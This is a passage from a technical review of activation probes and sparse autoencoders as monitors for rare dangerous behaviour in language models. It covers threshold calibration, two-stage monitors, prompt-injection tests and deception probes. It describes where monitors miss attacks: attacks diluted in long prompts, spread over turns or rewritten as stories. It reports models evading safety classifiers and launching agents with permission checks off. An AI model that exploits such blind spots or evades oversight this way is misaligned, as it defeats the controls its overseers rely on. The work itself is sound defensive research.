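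Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam in the style of the one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. With ten or twenty times as many positives, performance fell, especially when there were very few real ones. Some of the synthetic emails closely resembled one another, and the probes seem to have learned GPT-4o mini's style. Spam is also easy to imitate. If a misaligned model were the only system able to produce examples of its own misbehaviour, its operator could not easily check them.

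Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples in the spam experiment, which compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The trend was clearest with ten positives or fewer, but it had exceptions. On text messages, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than the 4-billion-parameter one. These results are promising for monitoring large models, but spam is familiar to all the models tested.

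Half the cases in every test set were positive. This is reasonable for measuring recall and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on how common positives are. However, it means the experiment tests only what happens when positives are rare in the training data.

### Do sparse autoencoders help when labels are scarce?

If SAE latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer labels than one that must find a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they selected the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with methods that used the activations directly, including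 ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

With so many methods and tasks, some SAE probe will win somewhere by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. They varied the difficulty in four ways:

- **Scarcity:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
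- **Imbalance:** between 5 and 95 per cent positives, in training and in testing.
- **Label noise:** up to half the training labels flipped.
- **Shift:** test inputs that differed from the training inputs, for example in language.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or noise. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Under distribution shift, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

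Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent for the phrase "living room" under a shift in language. It separated English sentences with and without the phrase at an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. An operator who chose such a latent by its description would expect it to detect the concept in any language.

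Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that pool latents over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that these probes beat the plain methods on 19.6 per cent of 60 tasks when the plain methods read only the last token, but on 8.7 per cent when the plain methods could also pool over tokens. In one case, a single SAE latent did better than logistic regression on sentences that a standard grammar dataset seems to have mislabelled.

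In the test where positives were rarest, they made up 5 per cent of cases, which is 50,000 times the rate of a one-in-a-million event. The study also reports AUROC throughout, so it does not show which method catches more cases at a very low false-alarm rate.

### Four tests of a fixed alarm

Gao tested whether a probe with a good AUROC makes a usable alarm in four settings. Before each test, Gao set thresholds on separate harmless cases, aiming for 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate would not exceed 5 or 10 per cent. The first setting used inputs labelled as high-stakes, from a benchmark that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. In the second, the monitor had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request before the model wrote anything. In the third, AgentDojo, the tool results given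 to a Qwen agent contained hidden malicious instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would obey them. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor had to predict whether a browser agent would fail at a task in customer-management software.

In each setting Gao compared a monitor that used only visible information, mostly text, with one that read activations and one that combined both. The results at the 5 per cent threshold were:

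| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% |
| Hidden instructions | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% |
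| | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% |
| | Activations, averaged over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% |
| Browser tasks | Text | 0.850 | – | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | – | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | – | – |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. Adding them to the text monitor raised recall by 26 percentage points on high-stakes inputs (95 per cent interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points on refusals (8 to 14). The text monitor for high-stakes inputs relied on word patterns, so activations might have added less to a stronger one. Some of the refusal requests appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that did not, activations still added 8 points.

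Gao had required a recall of at least 80 per cent at both thresholds, and no monitor achieved this. On high-stakes inputs, the shortfall was partly due to a cautious threshold. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for calibration and set the 5 per cent threshold at the highest score among them. At that threshold, the combined monitor raised false alarms in 0.7 per cent of cases, well below the permitted 5 per cent.

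An example shows how the averaged-activation monitor for hidden instructions could have an AUROC of 0.922 and catch none of the 38 dangerous cases. Suppose that 8 per cent of harmless cases score above every dangerous case, and the rest score below every dangerous case. A random dangerous case then scores higher than a random harmless one 92 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that only 5 per cent of harmless cases exceed lies above all the dangerous ones, so recall is zero. AUROC averages over all harmless cases, whereas a strict threshold depends only on the few with the highest scores.

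The AUROC is also calculated over single attempts, whereas the recall is calculated over cases. Gao planned ten attempts by the agent at each of 119 test cases, and 82 of the cases yielded at least one attempt that the monitors could score. Of those 82, 75 had at least one safe scored attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe one, and 31 had both. The recall is a stricter test because its threshold was calibrated on the highest score among a case's safe attempts. The averaged-activation monitor was also a secondary analysis. The main activation monitor, which read the last token, caught two of the 38 unsafe cases. With only 38 such cases, zero detections are still compatible with a true recall of up to about 9 per cent.

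At the looser threshold, the last-token monitor caught 20 of the 38 cases. It also raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 19 per cent, although Gao had aimed for at most 10 per cent. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a false-alarm rate at least that high would have had a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The harmless cases evidently differed between calibration and testing, which used different user tasks. At the 5 per cent threshold, every detection came from tasks in a single application, the messaging service Slack.

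Training the monitor for the strict threshold may help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao retrained the monitor to rank dangerous cases above the highest-scoring harmless ones and to ignore the rest of the ranking. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10 per cent threshold rose from 78 to 81 per cent, and there were fewer false alarms. When the same method targeted the 5 per cent threshold, recall fell from 72 to 57 per cent.

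### False alarms over many readings

A monitor that reads a task several times has several chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n readings has a false-alarm rate of p and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 5 per cent, this is 23 per cent for five readings, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty.

Successive readings of one conversation share most of their context, so they are usually not independent. If all the readings agree, the false-alarm rate per task stays at 5 per cent. If false alarms never coincide, it rises to np, which is 50 per cent for ten readings. Gao points out that where a monitor lies in this range cannot be determined from data on single readings, however much there is. An operator has to measure false alarms per task, for example by taking the highest score in each harmless conversation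 and using those maxima to set the threshold.

A monitor that scores every token can need a much lower false-alarm rate per token than per conversation. Suppose an operator wants one false alarm per million conversations, and each conversation has 1,000 tokens. If the readings are independent, the false-alarm rate per token must be about one in a billion.

Repeated readings also give the monitor more chances to catch a dangerous conversation. Ten independent readings, each with a recall of 20 per cent, together catch 89 per cent of cases. Monitoring many tokens is therefore worthwhile if danger persists over many tokens while false alarms come from isolated ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe on this assumption in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In training, they averaged its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that one token with an unusually high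 score could not flag a whole exchange.

Each training label marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a monitor that runs while the model is writing must score each token as it comes. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score on that text too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position in the loss in proportion to exp(s/τ), where s is the averaged score at that position and τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Low-scoring positions then hardly affect the loss, while a confident false alarm increases it greatly. Averaging and weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and the two together reduced it most.

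### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Suppose that an operator collects m harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5 per cent only if all m cases happen to score below the level that 5 per cent of harmless cases exceed. If the cases are independent, the probability of this is 0.95^m. To keep it at or below 5 per cent, the operator needs

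m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

which means at least 59 harmless cases. For a general false-alarm rate α, the number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α), or roughly 3/α when α is small.

| False-alarm rate to certify with 95 per cent confidence | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

With only these minimum numbers of cases, the operator must use the highest score as the threshold. With 93 cases, the operator can use the second-highest score and still certify a 5 per cent rate, and a lower threshold generally improves recall. Gao's browser test had only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration, too few to certify even a 10 per cent rate. Gao therefore set no threshold, so the table of results has no alarm figures for that setting.

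When dangerous conversations are very rare, a large service with three million unlabelled conversations can use them to limit a monitor's false alarms. Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the share of conversations that the monitor flags is close to its false-alarm rate or above it, and limiting all flags also limits false alarms. But if one conversation in a million is dangerous, the sample would contain about three dangerous ones. If one of them has the highest score, it sets the threshold, and the monitor may then miss other attacks like it. Someone has to inspect the highest-scoring conversations before fixing the threshold.

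The independence requirement is harder to meet, because thousands of near-identical requests from one automated script count as little more than a single case. The guarantee also no longer holds when traffic changes, as it did between calibration and testing in AgentDojo.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor's recall (the share of dangerous cases it catches) is at least 95 per cent, an operator has to test it on 59 dangerous cases, and it has to catch them all. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, it would take about 59 million conversations to get that many. Operators therefore test recall on attacks that they write themselves or pay others to attempt, which may differ from real attacks.

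### High-stakes requests and deception

McKenzie and colleagues obtained better results detecting high-stakes interactions, a broader target, than Gao did detecting hidden instructions. They defined a high-stakes interaction as one in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as a request for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six existing datasets that included medical records, mental-health conversations and tool use.

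McKenzie and colleagues' best design, an attention probe, scores each token and averages the scores using learned weights. Its mean AUROC was above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, its mean AUROC was comparable to that of fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and it used about a millionth of the compute. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe detected 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor detected 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes, like most of the language models they tested, could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

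Adding only 32 examples from the intended use to the probes' synthetic training data raised the average AUROC, and with more examples a probe outperformed the best prompted language model. However, half of those 32 examples were high-stakes, and an operator looking for a one-in-a-million event would have trouble finding 16 real cases.

The test sets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, and GPT-4o had removed the ambiguous ones. Real traffic has many ambiguous requests, which are likely to include the harmless cases with the highest scores, so the 43 per cent figure may be optimistic. High-stakes requests are also common in ordinary use, unlike requests from attackers.

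Deception is closer to the rare states that concern many safety researchers. Kramár and colleagues cite *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as evidence that probes can detect deceptive intent. The MASK experiment also supports this, since a few dishonest answers were enough to train a probe, and adding more honest answers improved it. But the models in MASK gave false answers because a prompt pressured them to. A model that conceals its own aims might represent the deception differently, and Tyagi and Heimersheim note that researchers still dispute whether models have coherent representations of this kind.

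### Attacks hidden in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Ordinary programming and defensive security work resemble such requests, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

Their main difficulty was length. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on short attacks inserted among whole code repositories. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 900 tokens of an attack sit among 900,000 others, an average over all tokens moves by only a thousandth as much as it would for the attack alone. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. The results show both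 problems:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest token for each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
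| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The heads in the fourth row are separate scores that the probe learns and then adds up. Kramár and colleagues chose the design in the fifth row for further experiments. It averages scores within short windows, as an attention probe would, and then takes the highest window. An attack must therefore stand out over several tokens, but it need not dominate the whole prompt. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

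Changes other than length also caused trouble. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 and 21 per cent, respectively. The probe had fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless questions about security (7 per cent against 14) but more on ordinary short prompts (0.7 per cent against 0.3).

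When attacks are very rare, a rate of 0.7 per cent is still far too high for an alarm that goes straight to a human reviewer. Google DeepMind recommends combining the probe with a language model.

### Probes as a first stage

In a two-stage monitor, a probe scores every case and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. If the probe passes on a share a₁ of harmless cases and the second stage flags a share a₂ of those, the overall false-alarm rate is a₁a₂. For example, if the probe passes on 5 per cent of harmless cases and the check flags 1 per cent of those, the overall rate is 0.05 per cent. Recall multiplies in the same way. If the probe passes on 90 per cent of dangerous cases and the second stage recognises 90 per cent of those, the monitor catches 81 per cent. However accurate the second stage is, it cannot catch an attack that the probe doesn't pass on, unless the case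 reaches it by another route.

The probe can therefore use a much lower threshold than an alarm could. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes had substantially better recall at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40 per cent, although passing on that much traffic would lose much of the reduction in computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. In an earlier Anthropic post, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that linear probes performed as well as a classifier 2 per cent the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

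Which cases should go to the second stage depends on how rare dangerous cases are. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, because those were the most uncertain. This worked well in their tests, where half the cases were high-stakes and the median lay between the two groups. When only one case in a million is dangerous, the median is the score of a typical harmless case, so the same rule would send ordinary conversations to the second stage and leave the most suspicious ones to the probe alone. An operator would have to send the highest-scoring cases instead.

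In Kramár and colleagues' version with two thresholds, the probe passed the 8 per cent of cases that scored between the thresholds to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. A combination can have a lower error than either of its parts because the parts make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

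The best evidence on real traffic comes from the system that Cunningham and colleagues built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers as it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. They ran the system on production traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 of every 100 cases, so the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic. It used about a fortieth of the compute that an earlier classifier would have needed to read every exchange.

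A shadow deployment cannot count attacks that no stage flagged, so recall on real traffic remains unknown. Cunningham and colleagues estimated robustness from deliberate attacks. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal one or no serious weaknesses about half the time, so the comparison does not show that the probe made the system more robust. It does support the claim that the probe greatly reduced the system's computation without an obvious loss of robustness.

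### How rare the events are in use

Laboratories now use this design in released models. According to SC World, a security news outlet, the cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first screen the model's internal activations for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the first stage flags. The safeguards block cybersecurity tasks or send them to a less capable model. The account draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

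Two other Anthropic system cards suggest how often models themselves misbehave. During internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports attempts to get around safety classifiers and very rare cases in which the model launched other agents with permission checks switched off. In both cards, these incidents made up less than 0.01 per cent of completions. Whatever kind of monitoring was used, the figures include only the incidents it caught, so the true rates may be higher.

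Even at one in 10,000, such events are far rarer than the positives in any test whose share of positives is known. In a test set that is half positive, positives are 5,000 times as common as that, and 500,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million event. The number of harmless cases is a more useful guide than the share of positives to what a test can show, because it limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can establish, even if the monitor raises no false alarms.

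| Test | Dangerous share | Harmless cases | Lowest rate it could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, hidden instructions | 46% | 75 | 3.9% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, largest test set | 50% | 1,492 | 0.2% |
| Kramár and colleagues, long ordinary prompts | over a third in all tests combined | 812 | 0.4% |
| Kramár and colleagues, short ordinary prompts | over a third in all tests combined | 33,132 | 0.009% |

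The largest of these could certify a rate of about one in 11,000, roughly 90 times higher than one in a million. Adding ordinary traffic would close that gap with fairly little effort. Measuring recall on real events takes much more work, because an operator has to look for misses among the cases the monitor did not flag. If one unflagged completion in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, reviewers who sample at random will read about 10,000 completions for each miss they find.

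## Whether superposition explains the observed failures

If a layer packs its features beyond the recovery threshold, a monitor that tries to recover them all will fail even with a perfect dictionary. Whether real layers do this depends on n, the number of features, and k, the number active together. Nobody has measured either one directly in a large language model. The published substitutes are the size of the trained dictionary for n and the average number of latents active at once for k.

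### Where Gemma-2-9B lies

Tyagi and Heimersheim used an SAE with 16,384 latents, 408 of them active on average, on a 3,584-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-9B. If each latent is one feature, δ = 3,584/16,384 ≈ 0.22 and ρ = 408/3,584 ≈ 0.11. For nonnegative features at this δ, the weak-threshold formula gives a boundary of ρ ≈ 0.34, or about 1,220 active features, so the layer would be at about a third of its limit.

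Other published dictionaries also fall below the boundary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

| Model | Dimensions | Latents | Active latents | Limit if latents are features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 16,384 | 408 | 1,220 |
| Gemma-2-9B, wider SAE | 3,584 | 262,144 | 259 | 470 |
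| gemini-embedding-2 | 3,072 | 131,072 | 128 | 470 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 4,096 | 131,072 | 128 | 670 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, Tyagi and Heimersheim give an average of 121 active latents but no dictionary width. The width hardly matters, because with 8,192 dimensions the limit would be about 380 even for a billion features.

For Gemma-2-9B, the answer depends on the assumed number of features, n. With k fixed at 408, the limit falls to about 470 for 262,144 features, 360 for a million and 250 for ten million. It drops below 408 at a little over half a million features. That many features is plausible, since BeFOND's results on the smaller Gemma-2-2B were still improving at 524,000 latents.

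For fixed linear readouts, n hardly matters. Reading 16,384 on/off features correctly on a typical token with 408 active would require at least 18,000 dimensions, five times as many as the layer has. If the figure of 408 active features is roughly right, linear readouts in this layer cannot recover every feature at once, although detecting one chosen feature with a probe is easier.

### Why active latents are a poor count of active features

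The designer of an SAE controls how many latents are active, through the sparsity penalty or a fixed k. The two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B average 408 and 259 active latents, and there is no reason to prefer either figure as the model's own k. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features together, while one with too many learns other meaningless mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that many commonly used SAEs allow too few.

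The count can also be too low because a specific latent has absorbed a general one and stands for two features, or too high because several latents cover one curved feature. An SAE omits weak features, which still add interference. Averaging the count across tokens hides the tokens with many active features, where a monitor is most likely to fail.

Dictionary width is also a poor estimate of n, the number of features. Many of Gemma Scope's latents probably overlap, according to its release notes, so 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

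Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how much the network uses them. They give latent i a share p_i of the total activation across a sample and compute

F = e^H, with H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

If the network uses 1,000 features equally, F is 1,000. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

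This count is unsuitable for rare features. If 1,000 common features share 99 per cent of the activation equally and a million rare ones share the rest, F is about 1,130, although n is just over a million. The recovery threshold depends on n because a decoder must rule out every feature that could be active, including those that almost never activate.

### How to recognise interference

The placement alone cannot show whether superposition explains the failures, but the pattern of a monitor's errors should help. If interference causes the errors, they should grow with the number and strength of the other active features and shrink in a wider layer with the same features active. A nonlinear decoder with the right dictionary should also remove many of them without new labels.

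With 408 other features of value 1 and random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.34. An idealised probe for a feature of value 1 would have an AUROC of 0.98. It would catch about 74 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but only 4 per cent at a rate of one in a million. Interference would therefore produce a good AUROC but poor recall at a strict threshold. Other causes can produce the same pattern, so only tests that change one condition at a time can distinguish between the causes.

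| Cause of the errors | Errors should rise when | Errors should fall with |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | more or stronger features are active | a wider layer, or subtraction of the other features |
| Distribution shift | inputs differ from the training data, however few features are active | labelled examples of the new inputs |
| A correlate of the label | the label and the correlate come apart | training examples that separate them |
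| A curved feature | the feature moves along its curve, away from the probe's direction | a probe that reads several dimensions together |
| Dense or unexplained structure | the part that an SAE cannot rebuild is large | a model of that structure |
| No single representation | the danger takes a form absent from training | a separate probe for each form |

### Tests on real models

Most of the evidence on width comes from the output layers of language models, where Liu and colleagues found smaller overlaps in wider models. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis did not measure intermediate layers, which most monitors read. A spam probe needed fewer examples on larger Qwen3 models, but larger models differ from smaller ones in far more than width.

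The prediction about nonlinear decoders has had only a weak test. On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA's codes were barely better for classifying text than the activations themselves. Interference may have been too small to matter in those tasks, or the learned dictionary may have been too poor to remove it. None of the probe studies discussed here reports how errors change with the number of active features for a fixed target. An operator could run a simple first test by adding harmless material to known dangerous prompts and checking whether misses rise with the number of active latents.

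Some experiments show that overlapping directions have consequences. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Stevinson and colleagues of adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to make a classifier fail. In synthetic classifiers with as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attacks failed. In vision transformers, attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the researchers narrowed a layer. Minegishi and colleagues studied fine-tuning on data that included insecure code, which can make a model misbehave more widely. Removing the half of the data whose features lay closest to toxic ones reduced Gemma-2-2B's misaligned outputs from 87 to 57.

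Bereska and colleagues found that, in networks with ample capacity for a simple task, training against attacks improved robustness but raised the count of effective features. The count fell only when the task was complex or the network small. If interference were the main cause of vulnerability to attacks, such training should reduce superposition. The result weakens that explanation but doesn't refute it, because the count depends on the fitted SAE.

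*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) tries to reduce interference directly by making language-model features almost orthogonal, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. Between the lowest and highest values of its parameter λ, one of its two measures of interference changed clearly on a dataset about animals, and the other on a dataset about locations. These results are about editing features, whereas a monitor only needs to read them.

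Several recorded failures have causes other than interference. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed most attacks in very long prompts because it diluted their signal, and a version that read short windows detected nearly all of them. Absorption occurs even when all the features are orthogonal.

### Distribution shift and correlates

Distribution shift explains many of the observed failures without assuming anything about feature geometry. Gao's monitor for hidden instructions raised too many false alarms on new tasks, and the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed many attacks rewritten as stories.

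Shift and interference can also act together, because unfamiliar text activates unfamiliar combinations of features. New labels might help by teaching the probe a new form of the danger or by reducing its response to interfering features. A decoder with an accurate dictionary could distinguish these cases. If it restores performance without new labels, the old target feature was still present but obscured by other features.

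A probe can also detect its feature almost perfectly and still fail to predict the errors an operator cares about. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested five language models that reasoned from context containing silently inserted errors. A linear probe detected the inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy with an inserted error fell to 1.2 per cent, while the probe's AUROC stayed the same. Removing interference from this probe would not help an operator predict wrong answers, because the probe already detects the inserted errors.

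In another example, described by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues tested SAE latents from the first layer of a chess model. The latents seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52, but the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares. Probes on a randomly initialised model scored 0.89 for castling rights, which are partly predictable from the move number and the notation.

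Not every probe relies on such a shortcut. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes for grammatical sentences were instead detecting probable ones. It changed the training sentences so that probability either favoured the correct label or worked against it. When probability worked against the label, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Monitor developers could run the same kind of control, for example by pairing attack requests with defensive ones that use the same vocabulary.

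### Curved features

Some features may not be single directions. Suppose a layer represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, and text without a day sits at the centre. A linear probe that doesn't flag the centre can flag only points on one side of a line through the centre, which is at most four of the seven days. More training data or less interference would not let it detect all seven. The squared distance from the centre detects every day, but it is a nonlinear combination of two readouts.

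Circles of this kind exist in real models. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in which Engels and colleagues replaced only the circular part of a layer's activations with values from another prompt. This produced most of the effect on the model's answers that replacing all of the layer's activations did.

Researchers still dispute whether the circle is a basic feature. Prieto and colleagues obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so the sparse additive model can also produce one. For monitoring, the circle's shape matters more than its cause, because the probe in the example above fails either way.

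Curved features also distort the estimates of n and k. Bhalla and colleagues found in tests on Llama-3.1-8B that SAEs used many more latents for a curved feature than it had dimensions. Michaud and colleagues expected latents that cover the same curve to have nearly parallel directions, so they compared nearest neighbours in SAEs for language and vision models. They could not tell whether common curved features were taking latents from rare ones, because the true feature frequencies and the shapes of the curves are unknown.

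### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly, and wider ones seem to approach a floor. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Shi and colleagues report a fit by Engels and colleagues in which an SAE with N latents leaves a share

0.186 + 2.708·N^(−0.317)

of the variance unexplained. This is 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 24 per cent for 262,144. The floor of about 19 per cent is an extrapolation beyond the widths they tested.

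Some of this residual could consist of rare features that no SAE has yet learned, but its structure suggests that it also contains something else. A linear function of the activation vector predicted the residual's squared length with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, and the tokens that small SAEs rebuilt badly were largely the ones that large SAEs rebuilt badly too. Engels and colleagues therefore propose that activations contain a dense component alongside the sparse features. A control experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI makes it plausible that such a component would limit how far wider SAEs can reduce the error. On random Gaussian data, which have no sparse structure, the SAE's error fell with width N as N^(−0.04), compared with N^(−0.26) on GPT-2 Small.

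A dense component would change where Gemma-2-9B lies relative to the recovery limit. If the 19 per cent floor acts like random noise, Luneau and colleagues' formula implies that even the best possible decoder could recover only about 380 active features out of a million, slightly fewer than the 408 active latents. This figure is rough, because a partly predictable residual is not random noise, but it shows that dense structure could make a sparse decoder fail in a layer that seems to be within the limit.

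The share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained does not show how much a monitor loses. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a small part, chosen for its influence on the model's output, and a remainder. The small part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping in another concept's small part put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. An SAE could therefore explain most of the variance and still omit something important, or omit a fifth of the variance and lose little that matters.

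### States with no single representation

Probing for deception assumes that deceptive answers share some pattern in the activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim cite Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* for the opposing view. A model may give a false answer to please a user, to play a role or to protect a goal of its own, and these cases may have nothing in common except the label people give them. A probe trained on one kind would then miss the others, even in a layer with no superposition.

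The MASK benchmark covers only false answers given under pressure. A direct test would be to train a separate probe on each kind of false answer and try it on the others. If the probes did well on their own kind but poorly on the others, that would favour this explanation, particularly if a probe trained on all kinds together also did poorly.

Chess tests by Karvonen and colleagues give some evidence that a labeled concept may lack a clean internal representation in the model, even if players find the concept natural. Linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and SAEs did worst on the same concepts.

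### Testing the sparse-feature assumption

Much of this argument depends on whether activations are sparse sums of fixed features. Peng and colleagues derive falsifiable predictions from that assumption. They prove that if a sufficiently rich sparse dictionary reproduces every activation vector exactly, no other well-behaved dictionary can do so with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total must activate at least twice as many on some inputs. They also prove that a near-optimal sparse dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common features, as long as those features do not always occur together.

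Small SAEs should therefore share many directions with all larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data should also share many directions. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched across datasets, compared with a median of 1 per cent for principal components.

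The third prediction was that large enough SAEs recover both general and specific features. Across word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level of generality was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases, such as words starting with "a", recovery of the general feature fell and then rose as the SAE grew. The dip disappeared when small SAEs could use as many active latents as large ones, so some apparent feature splitting may come from limiting the number of active latents too strictly.

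These results make the sparse model more credible for common features in embedding models, but they provide much less evidence about rare ones. The theorem guarantees recovery of a feature only if its frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the total frequency of all features ranked below the m most common, where m is the dictionary's size. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, the dictionary is guaranteed to recover on the order of m^(1/3) features. For 131,072 latents, that is about 50, up to an unknown constant factor. Simulations recovered a much larger share, but more common features were still more likely to persist across SAEs. The theory also assumes that activations have no residual, and the true n remains unknown.

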